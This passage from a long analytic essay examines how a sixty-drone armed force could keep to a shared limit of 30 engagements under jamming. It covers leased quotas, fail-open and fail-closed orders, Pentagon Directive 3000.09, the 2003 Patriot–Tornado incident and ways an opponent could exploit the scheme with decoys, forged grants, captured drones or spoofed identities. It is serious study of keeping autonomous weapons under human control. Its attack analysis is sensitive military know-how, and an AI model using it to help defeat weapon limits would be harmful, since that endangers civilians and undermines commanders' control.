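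Another reason for caution is that "consensus" has a looser meaning in this theory than in the work on ledgers. The members' values only have to end up close together, which is fine for heading or speed, but a budget needs an exact count. In the basic method, without jamming, the values finish within ε(n − 1) of one another, where n is the number of members and ε is a sensitivity that the designer chooses. With sixty drones and a sensitivity of half an engagement, two drones could settle on totals that differ by more than 29 engagements. A smaller ε gives closer agreement but requires more frequent transmissions.

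### Dividing targets over poor links

Drones also need links to avoid attacking the same target, and the theory on this is more encouraging. Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, ask which links a team can do without. In their model, each agent picks one task, prefers more valuable ones, and gains nothing from a task it can see another agent has taken. Their algorithm starts from a good division of the tasks and keeps only the links that stop an agent from leaving its task for one that another agent has taken. Drone i therefore needs to hear from drone j only if i could attack j's target and that target is worth more than i's own.

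When sixty drones can all reach the same sixty targets, each of a different value, the algorithm keeps 1,770 of the 60 × 59 = 3,540 one-way links that full communication requires. If the targets lie in three separate areas and each group of twenty drones can reach only its own, 570 links are enough. Collins and colleagues prove that the drones then settle on the same division of targets as with full communication, and that the division stops being stable if any of these links is missing. A drone with no record that another drone has taken a better target will switch to it, and the force will use two engagements on that target instead of one.

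This is a mathematical result, and the experiment measured only how long the algorithm takes to run. Kinsler and colleagues simulated message losses but did not test radios either. This literature leaves open how well real drones divide targets while a jammer drops a third or half of their messages. Even a good division of targets does not enforce a budget, since with perfect links the sixty drones would attack sixty different targets.

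### Sizing the ledger group and the quota

Short links are the hardest to jam, because a nearby drone's signal arrives much stronger than that of an equally powerful but distant jammer. It makes sense to keep all copies of a group's ledger inside that group, close together, and to use the long link to the force ledger only for renewals and extra rights.

The number of ledger copies a group needs depends on how many drones it expects to lose. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of being destroyed or out of contact, independently of the others. A single ledger is then usable 80% of the time, three copies with a quorum of two are usable 90% of the time, and five copies with a quorum of three 94%. Four copies that guard against one false member, such as a captured drone, need three working copies and are usable 82% of the time, hardly better than a single ledger.

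If each copy is out of action half the time, five copies are no more dependable than one. If each is out 60% of the time, a group of five works 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy, and the designer should give rights to individual drones instead.

The size of the quota depends on how long the outage lasts and how many targets a group is likely to meet during it. Suppose each group meets nine targets an hour on average, at random moments, and the commander accepts a 5% chance that a group runs out of rights before its link returns.

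| Expected outage | Average targets per group | Rights each group needs | What remains of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 0.4 | 2 | 24 in reserve |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 6 | 12 in reserve |
| 40 minutes | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 9 | 14 | 12 too few |

The lease has to cover the longest expected outage plus the time between renewals. If groups renew every five minutes and the designer expects outages of up to 20 minutes, the lease should run for 25 minutes plus an allowance for clock errors. Three groups would then exchange 72 renewal messages an hour with the force ledger, which is a light load even for a poor link.

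With outages of twenty minutes, the force of sixty drones therefore needs five ledger copies and six leased rights in each group, with twelve rights in reserve. The weak point is the assumption that targets appear at random moments. A group attacking an armoured column would use up its six rights in a minute or two, and would then have to stop if it had no link to the reserve. If the designer expects columns, or outages of an hour, no division of 30 rights will meet the 5% standard. The government then has to raise the limit or accept that some groups will run out while they still have targets.

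## Deciding what a cut-off platform may do

A quota sized for a twenty-minute outage does not determine what a group does when its link drops, or what it does if the link stays down for an hour. A limit *fails closed* if a platform that loses contact stops the limited actions, and *fails open* if the platform continues them. No design can both keep an exact total and answer every drone's request during a partition, so the commander has to choose before launch which drones may still fire.

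### Group C at minute five

Suppose each of the three groups leases 10 engagement rights for 20 minutes, starting at 12:00. At 12:05 a jammer cuts group C off from the force ledger and the other two groups, but C's drones can still communicate with one another. By then C has made 3 engagements, and two of its drones are on their way to attack two vehicles chosen by an operator. By 12:20, C will come across twelve vehicles, including those two.

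The commander could have given C any of five orders for this case. The force totals are based on A and B each using all 10 of their rights.

| Order on loss of contact | Vehicles C may attack after 12:05 | Most engagements C can reach | Most the force can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 of 12 | 3 | 23 |
| Finish engagements already authorised | 2 of 12 | 5 | 25 |
| Spend the quota until the lease lapses | 7 of 12 | 10 | 30 |
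| Fall back to the cap of two per drone | 12 of 12 | 40 | 60 |
| Act freely | 12 of 12 | 40 (all munitions on board) | 60 |

An order to stop at once is awkward to carry out. A bomb already released will still fall, so the order has to set the last moment at which a drone must turn away. It also has to specify what the drones do next, because waiting drains their batteries and landing may give the enemy a working weapon. The 7 rights that C gives up don't help anyone else, because the ledger can't reissue them without evidence that C didn't use them.

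A Ukrainian attack drone finished an authorised engagement in this way in November 2025, according to a Salon article by Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame. An operator selected a probable Russian tank, something disrupted the link, and the drone guided itself through the final stage of the strike. A human had judged the target, but such a judgment can be minutes old, and the drone may not recognise medics who have since reached the vehicle. An authorisation should therefore lapse sooner than a lease does. It should also name particular vehicles, because if C's operator had authorised attacks on any armoured vehicle in the valley, all twelve might count as authorised.

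With a quota, C may attack seven of the twelve vehicles. It has to stop after the seventh attack, even if that happens by 12:08, and it has to stop at 12:20 even if it has attack rights left.

If C falls back to the cap on each drone, its twenty drones can make two engagements each, or 40 in total. C alone could therefore exceed the limit for the whole force, even with every drone within its own cap. If A and B lost contact too and did the same, the force could make all 120 of its possible engagements. A programmer could cause this by accident by telling each drone to use its own count whenever the shared one is unavailable. The safe fallback is a fixed share of the total, as in Raghavan and colleagues' network limiters. For C, that share is its quota of 10.

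If cut-off platforms may act freely, the maximum here is the same 40 engagements, but only because the munitions run out. Twenty armed ground vehicles with enough ammunition for 200 engagements each could make 4,000.

### Noticing that the link has gone

Four of the five orders take effect when contact is lost, so the drones need a test for lost contact. If C stops after thirty seconds without a message, a patchy link will repeatedly stop and restart it.

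In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) address this switching problem for unarmed robots. Their robots follow a central planner while conditions allow, coordinate with their neighbours when they cannot reach it, and reconcile their records when they reconnect. The robots leave central control at one threshold and return to it at another, so that a group near the boundary does not flip back and forth. C could similarly treat the link as lost after one minute of silence and as restored only after three minutes of steady contact. The quota is the only order that needs no such test, because C follows the same rule with or without a link.

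Zhou and Hunt also list reasons for robots to cut their own links, such as hiding from an enemy listening for transmissions. The ten drones reported near Chasiv Yar cut theirs on purpose. If a connected group may make 10 engagements and a silent one 40, an officer can get the higher limit by switching off the radio. A cut-off group may need to coordinate differently, but losing contact should never give it more permission than it had before.

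### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its first version, from 2012, required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start choosing its own targets if its communications link degraded or failed. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that rule, but its definitions retain part of it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, so a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact is an autonomous weapon. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive does not forbid an approved weapon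 from continuing to select targets while out of contact.

More generally, the directive requires both kinds of weapon to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement. A lease is a natural way to meet the requirement because it puts the commander's time limit into the software. However, the directive sets no maximum number of engagements, either for one weapon or for several together.

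The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also leaves room for weapons that keep fighting through jamming. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications and jamming, but adds that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". When the Pentagon released the directive, Michael Horowitz, who ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called it "not a major policy change" and said it prohibited no particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported.

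The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before and dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, although it may have issued one without announcing it, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

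Whoever writes the update will have to reconcile two aims. Under the memorandum, AI systems should be robust, meaning that they keep performing outside their intended conditions, and controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A drone that keeps attacking without a link may be robust, but nobody can correct it until the link returns.

Recent official statements don't explain how humans would oversee a drone that can't reach them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, anticipates that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In November its technology chief, Emil Michael, called for "appropriate human judgment at every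 level" (Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*).

McAuliffe writes that Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack. Under a strict reading, a drone that lost its link before that point would have to break off the attack. Russian officials put more emphasis on being able to deactivate a system or restrict its targets. A quota would fit their preference for restrictions set in advance, but no one can remotely deactivate a drone that is receiving no signals.

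### Air-defence units that lose contact

Air-defence crews have had rules for lost contact for decades. American doctrine distinguishes three ways of controlling a missile battery. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters approves each engagement, except in self-defence. Under decentralised control, the battery engages on its own authority within standing rules, and headquarters steps in only to stop a mistake or prevent two units from firing at the same aircraft. A battery that loses all contact with higher headquarters goes into "autonomous operation", in which the crew still controls the weapons and the commander takes full responsibility for their fire.

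Whichever method applies, a weapons control status determines what the battery may shoot at:

- *Weapons free* allows fire at anything the crew has not positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight* allows fire only at targets that the crew has positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons hold* allows fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

A cut-off battery keeps working under the rules and orders it already has. This is a fail-open rule that restricts targets but not the number of engagements, so a battery under weapons tight could empty its launchers without breaking it. A drone force could restrict both by issuing C's 10 rights for use only under weapons tight.

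The doctrine is a weaker precedent for drones than it seems, because it assumes that a commander on the scene makes the decision. When group C loses its link, its planner may continue with no person there to notice that a target looks wrong.

### The Tornado of March 2003

Poor communications contributed to the deaths of two British airmen in 2003, even though the weapon that killed them had a crew. On 23 March, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down their Royal Air Force Tornado as it returned from a mission. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft electronically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

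The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the self-defence rules in force. The contributory factors it listed included overly broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

Autonomous operation was another factor. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. This left them without the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the links between Patriot batteries and other air-defence systems were too poor to rely on.

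The enemy had not jammed the battery, and the battery had not lost contact completely. A limit on the number of engagements would not have helped, because one was enough to destroy the aircraft. The case matters for lost-contact rules because a broken link also cuts off information. Group C would have an exact count of its remaining rights but might have no report that friendly troops had moved into its valley at 12:10. A commander who lets a cut-off group use its quota should therefore confine it to an area that friendly forces will stay out of until the lease ends.

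### The case for fighting on

If C stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can achieve as much with one jamming transmitter as by shooting down twenty drones, and can do it again the next day without using any missiles. An opponent who sees drones turn back under jamming will learn to jam before every assault, so the limit would stop the drones when the defenders most need them. Soldiers who counted on the drones would then die.

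Militaries also buy autonomy for places where platforms may be cut off. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It adds that humans exercise their judgment when they authorise force before a weapon is deployed, and that existing conventional weapons don't have continuous human oversight either; an artillery crew, for example, can't recall a shell it has fired.

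Russia's V2U drone is the clearest sign that armies act on this reasoning. McAuliffe writes that Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered V2Us found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and that the variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator in control. Fedorov said in July that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that picks its own targets without a radio link, though Ukraine had not mass-produced it. McAuliffe thinks drones with autonomous functions are still a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

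This is a strong argument against any limit that needs a working radio. It is much weaker against a limit on the force's total, which one-way drones such as the V2U can obey without radio contact if someone limits how many are launched. The comparison with artillery also supports a numerical limit, because an officer who fires thirty shells knows how many will land.

### What the replies give up

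Quotas issued before launch are the main response to jamming. If a jammer cuts C off at 12:05, C keeps its 7 remaining rights until the lease ends, so the opponent gains much less than it would against a force that stops when cut off. But C can attack only seven of the twelve vehicles, and the other five may reach the troops C was protecting. C can't use A's unused rights, and an opponent can also drain a quota with decoys. A longer lease protects against longer jamming but lets C act on an older decision.

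A cut-off group can't draw on rights held in the force ledger, so reserves help less than they seem to. A commander can instead hold back weapons that don't rely on a radio link to a drone, such as artillery or crewed fibre-optic drones, and send them to cover C's area when its rights run out. Their engagements must still fit within the total. These weapons also need crews, and a fibre-optic drone can fly only as far as its spool allows.

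A government could also add a separate self-defence allowance, which C could use after its quota ran out. Allowing each group 5 extra engagements would raise the force's ceiling from 30 to 45. The case for the allowance is stronger when it protects soldiers than when it protects drones, since losing a drone costs only money.

The allowance creates an incentive to relabel attacks as defence. Suppose C has used all 10 rights and then meets five vehicles with machine guns. Any of them could shoot at a drone, so a planner allowed to class them as threats can attack all five and bring C's count to 15. A drone can even create the threat by flying towards the gun. Attacks can also be mislabelled without any intent to evade a rule. In the Tornado case, the battery's software put a friendly aircraft in the one category that allowed immediate fire.

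Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 gives developers an incentive to label a weapon defensive. It exempts weapons from senior review if they defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against materiel targets while supervised by an operator who can intervene. A group that has lost its link has no such operator, so the exemption presumably shouldn't apply to a mode designed for lost links.

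Tying the allowance to a type of weapon would close most of this loophole. If only interceptors that can't strike the ground may draw on it, C can't use it against vehicles, whatever the planner calls them. The government could also include the allowance in the total, for instance by giving each group 8 rights for attack and 2 for defence. The ceiling then stays at 30, but up to 6 rights may go unused if nobody attacks the force.

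### What would decide between the positions

The choice depends largely on how much harm a thirty-first engagement would do. In a war as large as the one in Ukraine, an opponent would hardly notice whether one group had made 10 engagements or 15, and stopping a defence could easily do more harm than the extra five. In a confrontation that both sides are trying to contain, those five engagements could bring retaliation, and a fail-open rule would allow them when the commander cannot explain or halt them.

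How reliable the drones are without an operator also matters. If a correct engagement has value v and a mistaken one does harm h, firing without a human check is worthwhile only if the error rate is below v ÷ (v + h). If the harm is nine times the value, the drones must be wrong less than one time in ten, and if it is ninety-nine times the value, less than one time in a hundred. McAuliffe gives no error rate for the V2U or its Ukrainian counterparts, and armies that have one are unlikely to publish it. The rate would have to be measured under jamming, since drones that have lost their link may also have lost the information that keeps them from attacking friendly forces.

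The claim that limits invite jamming can also be tested. Where an enemy already jams constantly, a rule that stops C can hardly invite more jamming, though C still misses its targets. Elsewhere, exercise planners could tell the jamming team about the rule in half of the runs and compare how often the team jams in each half. If knowing the rule makes little difference, the argument for letting C fight on depends on the targets it would otherwise miss, which a commander can estimate from the length of past outages.

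On present evidence, a leased quota is the best default for the force of sixty, with attack rights and any defensive rights counted within the same total of 30. It keeps most of C's usefulness during a short outage, and jamming can't raise the total. It doesn't meet the objection when jamming lasts for hours or there is a massed assault, and a commander who expects either has to set a higher limit or a longer lease before launch.

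## How an opponent can exploit the coordination

A leased quota keeps a jammed group within its ten rights, but an opponent can also lure drones into wasting engagements, forge their messages, listen to them or capture the drones. Some of these tactics make the force stop too early, and others push it past its limit of 30. The effect depends largely on whether a drone needs a message to gain permission to fire or to lose it.

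### Blocked messages

Under a ledger, a quota or a lease, a drone needs a message to gain permission. If the message never arrives, the drone holds fire, so blocking messages can only lower the total. An opponent who wants an overshoot has to forge something or capture a drone.

By contrast, an opponent can push a force that counts engagements afterwards over its limit by blocking messages, because each drone may fire until a message tells it that the total has reached 30. Suppose groups A, B and C each add up the engagements that all three report, and a jammer cuts communication between them after 12. Each group can then make 18 more before its own tally reaches 30, bringing the force's total to 66.

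If the groups fall back to equal shares when the links fail, the force can still exceed its limit of 30. Suppose A had made 15 of the first 18 engagements, B 2 and C 1. A would stop, but B and C could each continue to 10, and the force would reach 35. Equal shares prevent this only if every group has kept to its share from the start, as it would under fixed quotas.

The signs of blocking are unanswered requests, failed renewals and a growing number of reserved rights with no report. A force that counts actions only after they happen may see no sign until the links return and the tallies disagree. The remedy is to hand out more rights before launch, though this strands some of them even on days without jamming.

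### Bait

An opponent can also use up the budget with decoys, without interfering with radio communications. If each decoy has a probability p of drawing an engagement, and none draws more than one, it takes about 30/p decoys to use up a budget of 30 engagements. That is 60 decoys if the drones attack half of those they meet, and 300 if they attack a tenth. Fewer are needed if drones strike the same decoy twice because they can't tell that the first strike destroyed it.

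With fixed quotas, bait in A's area can waste only A's 10 rights. If A holds 6 rights and can draw on a reserve of 12, the same bait can waste 18. With a single ledger or transferable quotas, bait in one place can waste all 30, because the software sends rights to whichever group reports the most targets. The clearest sign of baiting is a group that uses its rights much faster than the others without matching evidence of damage, such as burning fuel or return fire.

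One remedy is a stricter check before each engagement. Suppose the force has a budget of 30 engagements, 30 real vehicles and 60 decoys appear in random order, and the drones would attack 90% of the vehicles and half of the decoys. They would attempt 57 engagements, 27 of them against vehicles, so about 14 of the 30 permitted engagements would be against vehicles. If a stricter check approved attacks on 70% of the vehicles and 20% of the decoys, the drones would attempt only 33 engagements, and about 19 of the 30 permitted would be against vehicles. The stricter check would therefore let the force engage about five more vehicles under the budget, although without a budget it would engage six fewer. On days without decoys, the drones would let three vehicles in ten pass instead of one.

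Drones could also pool their sensor readings, but malicious members of the swarm could then mislead the rest. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) simulates a swarm in which malicious drones spread false readings and honest drones start to conform to them. About 60% of the honest drones were misled. The accuracy of the usual method of combining readings, which assumes that each drone's errors are independent, fell towards zero. The study's proposed defence stayed near 100% accuracy in most conditions and weakened only when malicious drones outnumbered honest ones two to one. A second drone's check is therefore most useful when it is made before that drone receives the first drone's conclusion.

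A rate limit gives people time to recognize decoys. With the token bucket described earlier, decoys would need at least 50 minutes to draw all 30 engagements, but the same limit would slow the response to a real assault.

### False reports and forged grants

Forged messages can make the count too high or too low. If a ledger accepts spend reports from anyone, thirty false ones freeze the force. A false grant gives a drone a right that nobody has deducted, so the total can reach 31. A false report that rights are unspent can do more damage. In the earlier example, a forged message that C made no further engagements would lead the ledger to reissue C's spent rights after its lease ended, taking the total to 34.

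Signs of forgery include a serial number that appears twice, a grant missing from the ledger, and a ledger that does not match the munitions left on returning drones.

Digital signatures are the main remedy. Before launch, the commander signs thirty numbered rights with a private key that stays at headquarters. Each drone carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so an opponent who captures a drone can't forge a thirty-first right. Each right should name the drone or group that may use it, because otherwise two drones could use copies of the same right. Drones should sign their reports too, and the ledger should accept a report about a right only from its holder, so that a captured drone can write off only its own rights.

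A common type of signature adds 64 bytes to each message, more than the whole 48-byte update in Raghavan and colleagues' network limiters. Managing the keys is a larger burden, because someone has to load them before launch and cancel them after a capture, and an ally's drones can't take part until both sides have exchanged keys.

Signatures don't fully protect transfers between groups. An opponent that controls C's ledger can sign over the same 7 rights to both A and B, which raises the possible total from 30 to 37. With the running totals described earlier, C's entries would show 14 rights given away from a quota of 10, but A and B will notice this only if they can compare records. A force that expects captures may have to route transfers through the force ledger, and groups then can't transfer rights when their link to it fails.

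Leases also depend on the holder's clock. A drone should keep time with its own clock after launch instead of accepting corrections by radio. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts by much less than a second in 20 minutes, but longer missions need a larger allowance for error.

### Captured drones

A captured drone can sign messages with a valid key. If it holds only its own rights, it can misuse at most its own two munitions. It can also reserve rights from its group and never use them. Limiting each drone to one unused right would contain this, but drones would then have to make a new request before each shot. The worst case is a captured drone that keeps its group's only ledger. It could approve every request, and the group's twenty drones could then make 40 engagements instead of 10. Keeping four copies of the ledger, as the 3f + 1 rule requires, lets the group outvote one false member but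 takes more messages. The signs of a captured drone are requests without engagements, or reports that never match what its neighbours see.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, used up to 24 small wheeled robots to test a way to silence dishonest members of a swarm. The robots drove around a floor of 3.6 square metres and estimated the share of white tiles, which was actually 25%. They recorded their estimates on a blockchain, a ledger that every robot copies and a majority must agree on.

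1. A robot stakes 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. The ledger rejects estimates that differ by more than 0.2 from the swarm's current figure.
3. Robots with accepted estimates get their stake back, plus an equal share of the stakes that the others lost.

With 16 robots and 3 rejected estimates, the other 13 share 120 tokens and gain about 9.2 each. Every robot also receives a small income at increasingly long intervals, but those that keep sending bad estimates soon run short of tokens. When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. When a quarter of the robots did this, plain averaging was off by more than 6.5 points. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation, and simulated swarms of up to 120 robots.

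The tokens resemble engagement rights, since the ledger stops a robot from spending the same one twice. The weakness is that robots earn tokens by agreeing with the others. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated dishonest robots that report figures 0.09 below the swarm's average. This is just inside the threshold of 0.1, so the robots drag the estimate down without losing their stakes. The paper attributes the 0.1 threshold to the 2023 study, but that study gives 0.2, which would leave such robots even more room. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), where robots jointly train a model, dishonest robots that sent good contributions collected more tokens than honest ones, especially when there were three or more of them. A drone should therefore never earn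 engagement rights through good behaviour.

Zakir and colleagues also let robots vote one another out. About every eight minutes, each robot lists the members it suspects, and any robot on at least half of the lists must leave. Newcomers can't vote until they have supplied a set number of valid estimates. In one simulation, twelve honest robots faced a stream of dishonest newcomers, with two more arriving after each removal. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, dishonest robots made up as much as 80% of the swarm, but their share fell below a third after arrivals stopped. When newcomers needed only one, dishonest robots reached 100% in some cases and their share stayed high. The dishonest robots also voted out honest ones, which can leave the ledger with too few members to continue.

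The voters also expelled some honest robots by mistake. Each setting had ten simulated runs, and the check with real robots used eight robots and one run per setting. For armed drones, a signed list of members fixed before launch is safer than a vote, but a replacement can't join until a commander adds it to the list. Probation is still useful, because a replacement could carry its own rights for a while before it holds a copy of the ledger.

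### One drone posing as several

If three of the five drones that hold copies of a ledger must approve each spend, one captured drone that passes as three of them can approve any spend. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The sign is several identities that seem to transmit from one place, or one identity that transmits from two.

*Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to detect false robot identities from their radio signals. A quadcopter turns on the spot and measures the directions from which each robot's signal arrives, including reflections from walls. Identities with the same pattern probably share one transmitter. In indoor tests with ten ground robots, the method caught about 96% of false identities and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest ones. In the hardest test, a simpler check based on signal strength caught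 74% and wrongly flagged 27%. In another experiment, two quadcopters had to stay close to the robots they served. False identities pulled them 3.77 metres from the best positions on average, and the direction-based method cut this to 2 centimetres.

These rates are good enough for positioning but not for enforcing a budget. If a captured drone presented ten false identities, each with an independent 4% chance of passing, at least one would pass in about a third of attempts. Among sixty honest drones, the check would wrongly exclude two or three. Gil and colleagues also assume that the attackers use simple radio equipment and that the quadcopters are honest.

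*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) objects that noise makes such guarantees only probabilistic and recommends signatures instead. All copies of a drone's identity carry the same signature, so they count as one drone. Gil and colleagues wanted to avoid handing out keys, which is difficult when robots join and leave the group. A force that lists its drones before launch can load the keys at the same time, and can keep the signal check to detect a stolen key.

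### Filtering out false counts

Another approach lets drones ignore extreme values without working out who is lying. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a filter for members of a network that repeatedly exchange a number with their neighbours. If up to F members may be malicious, each member discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below it. If there are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

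Whether the honest members end up agreeing depends on who can hear whom. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that they always do if, and only if, the network is "(F + 1, F + 1)-robust". This means that for any two separate groups of members, at least one of these statements is true:

- every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group
- at least F + 1 members of the two groups combined have that many neighbours outside their own group.

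The theorem covers malicious members that send everyone the same false value, in a network whose links don't change.

A network with many links can still fail to agree, even when nobody is lying. In one of the paper's examples, eight members form two groups of four, and each member hears its whole group and two members of the other. The network would stay connected after the loss of any four members. But with F = 2, if one group starts with a count of 12 and the other with 18, each member discards the two values it hears from the other group, so the groups never agree.

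Jamming removes links, so a force could lose this property without knowing it. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that testing a large network for it takes too much computing to be practical. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that relaying values over several hops reduces the number of links needed, though relays add traffic and delay. The filter also depends on an accurate count of members. In a simulation in *Crowd Vetting* (2020), the network could tolerate one adversary, but two spoofed identities exceeded that limit until the robots added a check for spoofing.

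Like the approximate agreement described earlier, even a working filter is unsuitable for enforcing a budget, because it guarantees only a value between the lowest and highest honest starting values. Suppose the limit is 30 engagements and honest ledgers hold counts of 20, 24 and 29 because some reports haven't arrived. If they settle on 24, the force will allow 6 more engagements when at least 29 have already happened, and the total can reach 35.

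### Traffic and known limits

The messages that keep the count accurate can also reveal the drones that send them. With a single ledger, a drone transmits just before it fires, when it most needs to stay hidden. Quotas avoid most of this traffic, though leases still need renewing. Strobel and colleagues found that each of the wheeled robots in a swarm of 120 sent 2.11 kilobytes per second, or about 7.6 megabytes an hour. The 72 renewal messages an hour calculated earlier would total perhaps 15 kilobytes.

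Unusual losses can indicate that the opponent is using this traffic. Suppose 15 of the sixty drones hold ledger copies and 8 of the first 12 lost are among them. If the losses were random, the chance of that many or more would be below one in a thousand. The remedies are short-range links, renewals at fixed times whether or not a group needs rights, and moving the ledger between drones. Short-range links require extra flying, fixed renewals add messages, and moving the ledger requires a handover that could fail.

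If a fleet is limited to 30 engagements, an opponent who knows this can count them and attack after the thirtieth. Attacks that repeatedly begin soon after the limit is reached would be a sign of this tactic. To make the limit harder to predict, a commander could draw it at random from 20 to 30 before each launch, which would reduce the number of permitted engagements by five on average. Artillery that the limit doesn't cover could still fire after the thirtieth engagement, so the opponent would gain less by waiting, but the force as a whole could then exceed 30. Keeping the limit secret would make it less useful for preventing escalation, because an opponent who doesn't know about it can't be reassured by it. A government could announce that a limit exists without disclosing the number.

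### Effects on each design

This table assumes that the force has not yet applied the remedies.

| Design | Blocked messages | Bait in one area | Forged messages | One captured drone | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ledger | Drones without a right stop | Can waste all 30 | Freeze the ledger or add rights | Ties up rights, or approves everything if it holds the ledger | Before every shot |
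| Several ledger copies | All stop if no quorum can form | Can waste all 30 | Same as single ledger | Outvoted if there are four copies and it holds one | Highest per shot |
| Fixed quotas | Groups continue | Wastes 10 | None between groups to forge | Can break its own group's quota if it holds that ledger | None between groups |
| Transferable quotas | Transfers stop | Can waste all 30 | Add rights | Can give the same rights away twice | During transfers |
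| Leased quotas | Groups stop when the lease ends | Wastes 10 per lease | Extend leases or reissue spent rights | Same as fixed quotas, plus false counts | Regular renewals |
| Quotas with a reserve | Groups lose the reserve | Wastes 18 | Add rights or drain the reserve | Same as fixed quotas, plus draws on the reserve | Renewals and draws |
| Counting afterwards | Overshoot | Can waste all 30 | Low reports cause overshoot, high ones stop the force | Can hide its own engagements | Constant |

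### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Strobel and colleagues limited the wheeled robots' communication range to 10 centimetres in an arena 190 centimetres wide, partly to shut out remote attackers. With eight robots in that space, most had no connection most of the time, much like a jammed force, yet the swarm still reached an accurate estimate. The robots ran the ledger on cheap computers with a 1 GHz processor, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.

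The differences between these experiments and a real conflict matter more. The robots lost contact when they wandered apart and soon met again, whereas a jammer can keep groups separated for as long as it operates. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit such splits to gain a majority in one part of the swarm. Their ledger also added records at least 15 seconds apart, which is too slow for a vehicle that is in the open for ten seconds. The dishonest robots followed fixed scripts, while a real opponent would adapt after seeing the defence. Above all, an error of two percentage points in estimating the share of white tiles counts as a success, but exceeding a limit by two engagements is a failure. None of the experiments, with wheeled robots or quadcopters, involved jamming, drones destroyed mid-task or irreversible actions. They support the use of signatures, fixed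 membership and several ledger copies, but their error rates are a poor guide to how often a real force would break its limit.

### Whether caps alone would be safer

If each of sixty drones is capped at two engagements and the force has no shared limit, an opponent has no ledger to freeze and no grants to forge. A captured drone puts only its own munitions at risk, and jamming doesn't affect the count. To disarm the force with decoys, the opponent must draw 120 engagements. If the drones attack half the decoys, that takes 240 decoys, compared with 60 under the shared limit. An officer who expects a capable opponent could reasonably prefer per-drone caps to a shared limit that the opponent can exploit.

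Most of the advantage, however, comes from allowing 120 engagements. A government that insists on a limit of 30 without sharing must disarm at least half the drones, and then 60 decoys are again enough. Its force would also waste more engagement rights than one with group quotas, which could attack about twice as many targets in the earlier example. If an opponent defeats the shared limit completely, the per-drone caps still hold the force to 120 engagements, as they would alone.

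The remaining disadvantage of a shared ledger is that an opponent can freeze it. This risk is serious if drones must reach a distant ledger before each shot, and per-drone caps alone may then be the better choice, even though half the drones must fly unarmed. The risk is small if each group holds signed rights before launch and keeps several ledger copies close together. That arrangement is probably better than caps alone for a government that needs total engagements to stay at 30. A government that could accept all 120 engagements has no reason to take the extra risk.

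## Testing whether a fleet-level limit holds

An evaluator deciding whether to accept the force of sixty drones needs evidence that it never makes more than thirty engagements before a human decides again. Five tests can provide that evidence, and running them from cheapest to most expensive can reveal a bad design before anyone pays for a field trial. The system under test leases six engagement rights to each group, keeps twelve in reserve and caps each drone at two engagements.

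### Checking every case in a small model

The first test requires only a precise description of the rules and no drones. It checks that engagements made plus outstanding rights to engage never exceed the limit, which is the invariant behind every shared-budget design.

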